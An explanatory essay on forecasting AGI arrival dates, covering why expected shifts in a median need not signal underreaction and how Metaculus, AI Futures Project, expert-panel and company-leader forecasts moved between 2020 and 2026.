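Suppose someone puts 60% on AGI arriving in 2060 and 40% on 2030, and is about to see evidence that shows which is right. There is a 60% chance that all their forecast dates become 2060 and a 40% chance that they all become 2030, so each date will be 2048 on average.

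| Measure | Before the evidence | Average after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean date | 2048 | 2048 |
| Median date | 2060 | 2048 |
| 25% date | 2030 | 2048 |

This person can rationally expect their median to move 12 years earlier on average and their 25% date to move 18 years later. Their beliefs aren't mistaken, and they have nothing to "price in". An expected shift in a median therefore doesn't prove underreaction, even if the median is expected to shift on average and isn't just likely to shift.

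Most AGI forecasts, like the Metaculus one from early 2025, have a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the median. If a forecaster learned the true date, it would become their median, so the average of their possible final medians is the mean of their current forecast. A forecaster with this kind of distribution should therefore expect their median to end up later on average, although it will end up earlier about half the time.

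Forecast dates also move later with each year that passes without AGI. Suppose AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving in each year. The median arrival date is then 6.6 years away, because 0.9^6.6 is about 0.5. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the median date has moved a year later. This is consistent with the rule, as the mean date shows. The mean is ten years away, and it has a 90% chance of moving one year later and a 10% chance of moving nine years earlier because AGI arrives this year, so its expected change is zero. People who compare old forecasts with new ones always do so before AGI has arrived, so they see only the moves to later dates.

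*Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out this effect for many kinds of event. For anything that might happen by a deadline, the probability should fall as time passes without it. At 10% a year, the chance of AGI within ten years is 65%, and if five years go by without it, the chance of AGI in the remaining five is 41%. The post also covers events that become more likely as time goes on. India, with an estimated 160 nuclear warheads, could not have 200 without first having 161, so a few early months without new warheads are only weak evidence about whether it will reach 200 by the deadline. AGI may be similar if several advances have to come first. Waiting would then push the forecast date back more slowly, but waiting alone would never bring it forward.

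If nothing else changes, a year without AGI pushes a forecaster's median date later, so the date moves earlier only if news or rethinking more than offsets this drift. If a forecaster gives AGI a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, and their median date is the same after a year without it, they have raised that yearly chance to about 11.7%. Moving the median date several years earlier therefore takes more good news for AI, or more rethinking, than the size of the move suggests. We can't infer from this whether the next piece of news will move forecasts earlier or later.

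### Predicting other people's forecasts

The main reply to the objection is that the rule applies to one person's beliefs over time, not to what they expect other people to believe. If you have seen a strong new model and your neighbour hasn't, you can confidently predict that your neighbour's timeline will shorten. Likewise, if you think Metaculus forecasters are slow to update, you can predict how their forecast will move. Your own probability should already be where you think the evidence will take theirs, so you expect their forecast to move and yours, on average, to stay the same.

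An April 2026 LessWrong post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, makes this distinction. Its author writes that Bayesians should not be able to predict which direction they will update in, but that the history of other people's updates is useful information and a reason to update now. The first claim is a common mistake, as the boat and the three steps show. The second can be right, depending on why those people updated.

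A crowd's average forecast can lag behind the evidence even when no individual forecaster is slow to update. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of a war in which many people predict an 80% chance of occupation, before events show that the real figure is more like 10%. A few newcomers predict 10% each day, but the old predictions stay in the average. If a hundred people said 80% and twenty newcomers say 10%, the simple average is still 68%. Metaculus uses a somewhat better formula, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem. An onlooker can safely predict that the average will keep falling, but should base their own forecast on the newcomers' 10% rather than on extrapolating the trend.

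It's harder to know what to do when the lag is in people's judgement. In May 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could handle language and play games, and the Metaculus date for the weaker kind of AGI moved sharply earlier. Yudkowsky said he hadn't updated at all. In the comments on Jotto999's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that Metaculus should have moved sooner, since Gato only combined components that others had already published. But David Johnston, who had a forecast on the question, replied that his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one system that did both. Gato resolved that doubt, and he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. His update was reasonable given what he had doubted, even if Kokotajlo was right that the technology was no surprise. Nobody could have told from the forecast's movement alone whether forecasters were late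 to update or had learned something new.

Even if you can predict how other people's forecasts will change, you don't always have to follow them. Elga (2007), in the philosophy paper *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes complete deference to an adviser as believing what you expect the adviser would believe if they also had your extra evidence. Suppose the Metaculus forecast gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035, and you expect it to give 55% on average in a year's time. If you think next year's forecasters will know everything you know and judge it well, your own forecast should be 55% today. If you expect the rise because they will copy one another, you can stay at 40%. The same test applies to your future self, which is why the nervous flyer shouldn't update in advance.

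A run of revisions is some evidence that forecasters are slow, so the claim that a predictable trend can't be evidence is too strong. But it may be weak evidence. In the three-step example, a rational forecaster produces an unbroken run 51% of the time. Even if a slow forecaster *always* produced one, seeing the run would multiply the odds that this forecaster is slow by less than two. If you started with a 20% probability that the forecaster was slow, you would end with 33%. You would also need to know how slow they are to choose a new date.

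The trend-of-updates argument therefore works when someone has a separate reason to think that particular forecasters lag, such as an average that still includes old predictions or public news that the forecasters haven't taken in. That reason, not the number of past updates, determines how far to move. The objection holds against people who extrapolate their own past updates. If they have already counted everything they know, those updates give them no reason to raise their probability again, however confident they are that the next change will be upwards.

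## How the forecasts moved from 2020 to 2026

After Todd published his review, forecasts of AGI moved later for the rest of 2025, then earlier again in 2026. The Metaculus question on general AI shows this most clearly, because people have been answering it since August 2020.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote in a review for 80,000 Hours (2026) that the median date on Metaculus for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later. In late October 2025, the median was June 2033. A copy of the Metaculus page kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, shows September 2032 in mid-March 2026. By early December, the median was 15 April 2030.

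| When people made the forecast | Median date for general AI | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 years |
| October 2022 | 2040 | about 18 years |
| March 2023 | about 2033 | 10 years |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| By October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | about 4 years |
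| December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3.4 years |

The table leaves out the drift in 2021 towards later dates, which gwern pointed out when Gabe M fitted a line to the data. It also leaves out a separate Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI, which has easier conditions. When the general-AI median was 8 November 2030, Metaculus's forecast for the weaker milestone was 3 September 2027, so confusing the two questions can make the forecast appear to have dropped by about three years.

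Todd was right that this forecast had shortened enormously, but it hasn't shortened steadily. The median date is now about 40 years earlier than it was in 2020, and about 37 years of that change had happened by March 2023. In January 2026 the median was roughly where it had been almost three years before. At the start of 2025, someone extrapolating the trend would have chosen a date before July 2031, but the forecast then lengthened by more than two years. Extrapolating the new trend in January 2026 would have given a date after November 2033, just before the forecast shortened by more than three years.

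The starting point for 2025 is uncertain. A copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* from that February shows a median of 4 April 2030 instead of July 2031, perhaps because it held an older value. Measured from 4 April 2030, the median has moved by eleven days in nearly two years.

Even so, forecasters' views can change a lot while the date stays the same. The forecasters in that February copy gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by October 2026. It didn't, so they had to move that 25% to later dates. If they had changed nothing else, their new median would be the date by which they had previously given a 62.5% chance. That is roughly 2034, about halfway between their old median of April 2030 and their old 75% date of April 2038. The actual median is about four years earlier, and only good news about AI progress, rethinking or a change in who was forecasting could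 explain the difference.

### Why opinion reversed twice

In late 2024 and early 2025, many people shortened their timelines because of OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Wiblin's review for 80,000 Hours, they had hoped that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, would also make models good at messier work. It mostly didn't, and although the new models were much better at mathematics, they still couldn't reliably book a flight.

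Analysts also calculated that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from letting models think for longer. Going from no thinking time to a minute is practical, but the world doesn't have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred for ordinary questions. The other source of improvement was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. This turned out to be very inefficient. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that it might yield a millionth as much per unit of computing as the older method of predicting the next word.

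Wiblin wasn't confident in this explanation. AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before, and each time they had found something else to scale up. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he described the first review as possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. While he was finishing it, programmers were discovering that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects on its own. As far as he could tell, more data and computing had worked again, without progress on the obstacles that people had been worrying about, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job.

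He lists four other reasons for expecting AGI sooner. AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up the company's research, and its Mythos model arrived about three months ahead of the previous trend. Fourth, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that AI's cost stayed at about 3% of a person's as the tasks it completed got longer, which meant that long thinking times were less of a constraint than Wiblin had said in January.

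The evidence was mixed. An AI system running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Overall, Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year, which he thought was typical of the people he reads.

An index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI rose at a roughly constant pace from September 2024 onwards, while forecasters lengthened their timelines and then shortened them again. This suggests that those who added two years and then removed them overreacted at least once. But their reversal doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, because a forecast depends on whether progress will continue as well as on how fast it has been. In mid-2025 there were good reasons to doubt that it would continue, and forecasters could not have known that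 the models of late 2025 would remove some of that doubt.

### Forecasters who began with early dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published an unusually complete record of its members' changes of mind. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) thought 2027 was the most likely single year when they published the scenario, but their median dates were somewhat later.

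The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Daniel Kokotajlo's and his colleague Eli Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some older figures are for similar milestones, and Kokotajlo's 2018 median was inferred from a single probability. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that they reported in April 2026.

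| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | none recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | none recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median fell by 40 years between 2018 and November 2020. Extending that trend until the median matched the current date would have put AGI in mid-2021. His median instead stayed between 2027 and 2030 for the next five years, and in November 2025 it was 2030 again. Most of the change came from Lifland, whose median started 30 years later than Kokotajlo's. Much of the shortening seems to have come from people with late dates catching up with people who already had early ones, which gives no reason to expect the early dates to move.

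Lifland writes in his notes that he doesn't remember exactly why his median went from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In 2025 he moved his median later after correcting errors in the group's forecasting model.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both forecasters predicted earlier dates for a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which an AI company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They relied mainly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *time horizon* is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with 50% reliability.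 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the length of task an Automated Coder would need to handle (at 80% reliability) from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. Unlike the new doubling time, which rests on data, this cut is a judgement that other people could reasonably make differently.

The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even using their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody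 deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks these people are right to shorten their forecasts but that most are doing so late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says many of the updates look like "people fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. This is a much better case for underreaction than a trend line, because it identifies the public evidence that people neglected. He still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher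 in 2027 at a little under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's figure, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

### The 2026 expert panel

A panel of experts surveyed that spring gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast whether, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and if so, when. AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

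The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

These dates are earlier than the experts' overall dates, because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. A 50% chance by 2050 *if* AGI arrives before 2100 is a 40% chance overall. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which falls in about 2057 on a straight line between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. By the same method, their overall 25% date is about 2042.

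The superforecasters' 2047 is 13 years earlier than the 2060 that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, but the real shift may be larger or smaller than that. The 2047 forecast is for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job, which is much harder than meeting the tournament's four conditions, so the real shift could be larger. However, the 2047 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which makes the shift look larger than it is. Nobody can say which effect is bigger without asking the same people both questions.

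The institute did ask the same 264 experts and superforecasters one question twice, about nine months apart, but it was about how much AI would matter by 2040, not when AGI would arrive. They answered on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Newcomers can't explain the rise, because the same people answered both times. But the rise was small, and while 15% of participants moved up by more than a point, 11% moved down by more than a point.

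This panel can't test Todd's prediction that published AI researchers would give shorter dates in their next survey, because both the sample and the question are different.

### Whether company leaders always say "a few years"

A reader of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that Dario Amodei had said in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and was still giving the same two-to-three-year forecast 20 months later. The reader compared this with Elon Musk's claim, made almost every year from 2015 to 2025, that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

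Repeating the same interval once is weak evidence of bad faith or bad judgement. Someone who honestly gives AGI a 24% chance of arriving each year has a median date 2.5 years away. If 20 months pass without AGI, which has a 63% chance of happening, their median date will still be 2.5 years away. Musk's record is much worse. If "a year away" means a 50% chance within the year, the probability of being wrong ten years in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

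The leaders' predicted dates haven't all moved later as time passed, either. Demis Hassabis shortened his timeline by several years around the end of 2024. In October 2025, according to a TechCrunch headline listed on Metaculus, Sam Altman said OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, a prediction that can be checked at that date.

Anthropic has committed itself to the most testable date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making such a prediction, but argues that it should be more precise and is unlikely to come true. Amodei's forecast of two to three years, counted from January 2025, meant 2027 or the start of 2028. In July 2026, Wiblin thought Anthropic was still aiming to automate AI research fully in 2027, so its target had not moved back a year for each year that passed. If powerful AI has not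 arrived by the spring of 2027, and Anthropic then says it is two more years away, the reader's complaint will be much stronger.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but some forecasts of smaller steps can now be checked. On 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that any model could complete with 80% reliability took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its spring panel how long they would be by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

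An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's trend until mid-2024 (for its 50% measure), but by 2026 the doubling time had been about four months for well over a year. At that rate, the end-of-year figure would be more than six hours. The panel seems to have forecast the old trend after the new one was public, which is consistent with underreaction. However, the Mythos result is a single measurement of a single model, and Wiblin suggests that Mythos jumped ahead of the trend because it was much larger than earlier models. He expects a similar jump whenever a company trains a new largest model, with progress returning to its old pace in between.

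Other forecasters also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. His own March 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 were too slow as well. In July 2022, Lifland similarly admitted underestimating progress on two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of exam questions across many subjects. More recently, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who expected models to handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy to check. The real figure was about 20 times.

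The most confident forecasters, by contrast, expected progress too soon. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They revised this to about 75% in July. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks especially loud predictions, listed five as settled by September, four of them wrong. The wrong ones included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. So few predictions, chosen for being loud, can't show how accurate company leaders are in general. Some of the misses were also narrow. By mid-2026, for example, Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders say will happen in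 six months takes between six and 18 months.

Forecasters have also been too optimistic about some tasks. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecast dates for AI milestones with the dates when AI reached them. Forecasters expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, but it had done neither when the table came out. AI reached other milestones early. It could write simple Python algorithms in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, and answer open-ended factual questions in 2022, four years ahead. Todd dates the Python milestone to 2023, however, so the date AI reached it is open to argument.

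There is decent evidence that experts and superforecasters have recently been slow to account for progress on software and other work that is easy to check, so it would be reasonable to expect them to raise their forecasts of task length. How much that should shorten an AGI forecast depends on the definition. The panel's AGI has to be good at every desk job, including jobs where nobody finds out for months whether a decision was right, and the Metaculus version also has to assemble a model car. Wiblin thinks nobody has yet measured whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on tidy work or falling further behind. A forecaster who underestimated progress on coding may still be right about progress on other work, or may even overestimate it.
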